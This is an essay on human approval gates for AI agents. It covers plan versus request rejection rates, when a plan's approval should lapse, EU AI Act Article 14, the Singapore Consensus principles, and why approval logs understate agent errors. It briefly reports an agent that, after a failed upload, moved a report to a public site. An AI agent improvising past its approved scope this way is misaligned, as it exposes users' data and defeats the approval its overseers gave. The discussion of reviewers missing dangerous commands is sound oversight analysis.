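Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests, and offers this as evidence that people scrutinize plans more. They may, but the difference could also arise because a plan contains many steps that a user might object to. If users had an independent 3 percent chance of objecting to each step, they would reject about 39 percent of 16-step plans without examining any step more carefully than an individual request.

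People may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, and 34 percent when it is about to run a risky command. Rejecting a plan is an easy way to redirect the agent, since it has done no work yet. A fair test would put the same dangerous step in a plan and in a single request, then compare how often people notice it.

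Plans and individual prompts also reveal different errors. The owner can see from the plan that it includes new lighting the warehouse doesn't need, but can't tell when approving "order shelf units" that the agent will later type 120 instead of 12. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research finding that even experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

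Checks partway through a task can limit how far an error spreads. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points reduced the time to complete a task by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. This suggests that a few well-placed checks need not slow the work, though it is evidence about efficiency more than safety.

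### When a plan's approval should lapse

Under NEPA, an agency can write a *programmatic review* of a whole program, such as forest thinning across a region, before anyone proposes individual projects. Later reviews can build on it through tiering, as the offshore drilling reviews did. Congress specified how long and in what circumstances agencies may build on a programmatic review without further review, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 (FRA)*, a set of questions and answers about the 2023 amendments.

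The statute lets an agency rely on a programmatic review for five years, unless substantial new circumstances or information bear on the analysis. After five years, the agency must reevaluate the analysis and its assumptions before relying on it again.

Approval of an agent's plan should work in much the same way, but over a much shorter period. A forest may change little in five years, while a supplier's price can change overnight. The owner's approval of the warehouse refit should lapse when:

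- the budget or the time limit runs out, perhaps after two weeks;
- the agent wants to depart from the plan, for instance by using a fourth supplier;
- a fact behind the plan changes, such as a price or a supplier's bank details;
- a step fails and the agent proposes a way around it;
- the company changes the agent's model or tools.

A failed step matters because agents often improvise afterward. When an agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report, it turned to a public site. Someone who had approved "share the report" would not have had that in mind.

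Approving a plan shouldn't authorize every action in it, even if the plan is current. A broad approval can miss the main danger, as the early reviews of the Deepwater Horizon well did. If the owner approved the refit without seeing any bank details, the gate should still check the account before each payment, because the approval shows that the company wants the shelves but not that the money is going to the right account.

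### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Laws and official guidance increasingly call for human oversight, but they specify little about how well it must work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Another article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

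Under the original act, Article 14 would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company should confirm which date now applies to its system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, so it would normally apply to an agent that screens job applicants but not to one that buys office supplies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the level of oversight should match the risk of each action an agent takes, from an audit afterward to approval beforehand, which is similar to the argument for an approval gate.

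Article 14 sensibly mentions automation bias, but awareness may not help much. In the survey, developers who knew of incidents approved more actions without close review than those who didn't. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but don't address whether they realistically can at each decision. A company could install a stop button, train its staff and still have reviewers who miss six of every seven dangerous commands. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require companies to measure how many dangerous commands their reviewers catch.

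### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies that May, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It is not law. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. They include *least privilege*, which means giving an agent no more access than its task needs, and *interruptibility*, which means people can pause, redirect or stop an agent and the agent can't tamper with the controls.

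The principle on human oversight calls for human decisions at defined points, since people can't approve every action. These points are based on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. The principle also cites guidance from the Singapore government that recommends requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and anything the user has marked as off limits. The contributors treat approval fatigue as a known weakness, and the alternatives they list include reviewing actions in batches and using other AI systems to help.

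They also recommend *graduated autonomy*, in which a company starts with strict approval requirements and relaxes them as the agent proves reliable. Similarly, the purchasing company's owner could start with a $20 payment rule and raise the limit as the record grows.

Whether it is safe to remove approval prompts because of an agent's good record depends on where the record comes from. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 payments are wrong, and the reviewer catches 13.6 percent of errors. The approval log would contain one or two justified refusals, so the agent's error rate would appear to be about a seventh of what it is. A tired reviewer would make the agent look even more reliable, and the company would then remove prompts because nobody had been reading them. The company should therefore count errors using bank statements, deliveries and suppliers' complaints, not the approval log, which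 only shows how often someone clicked "allow".
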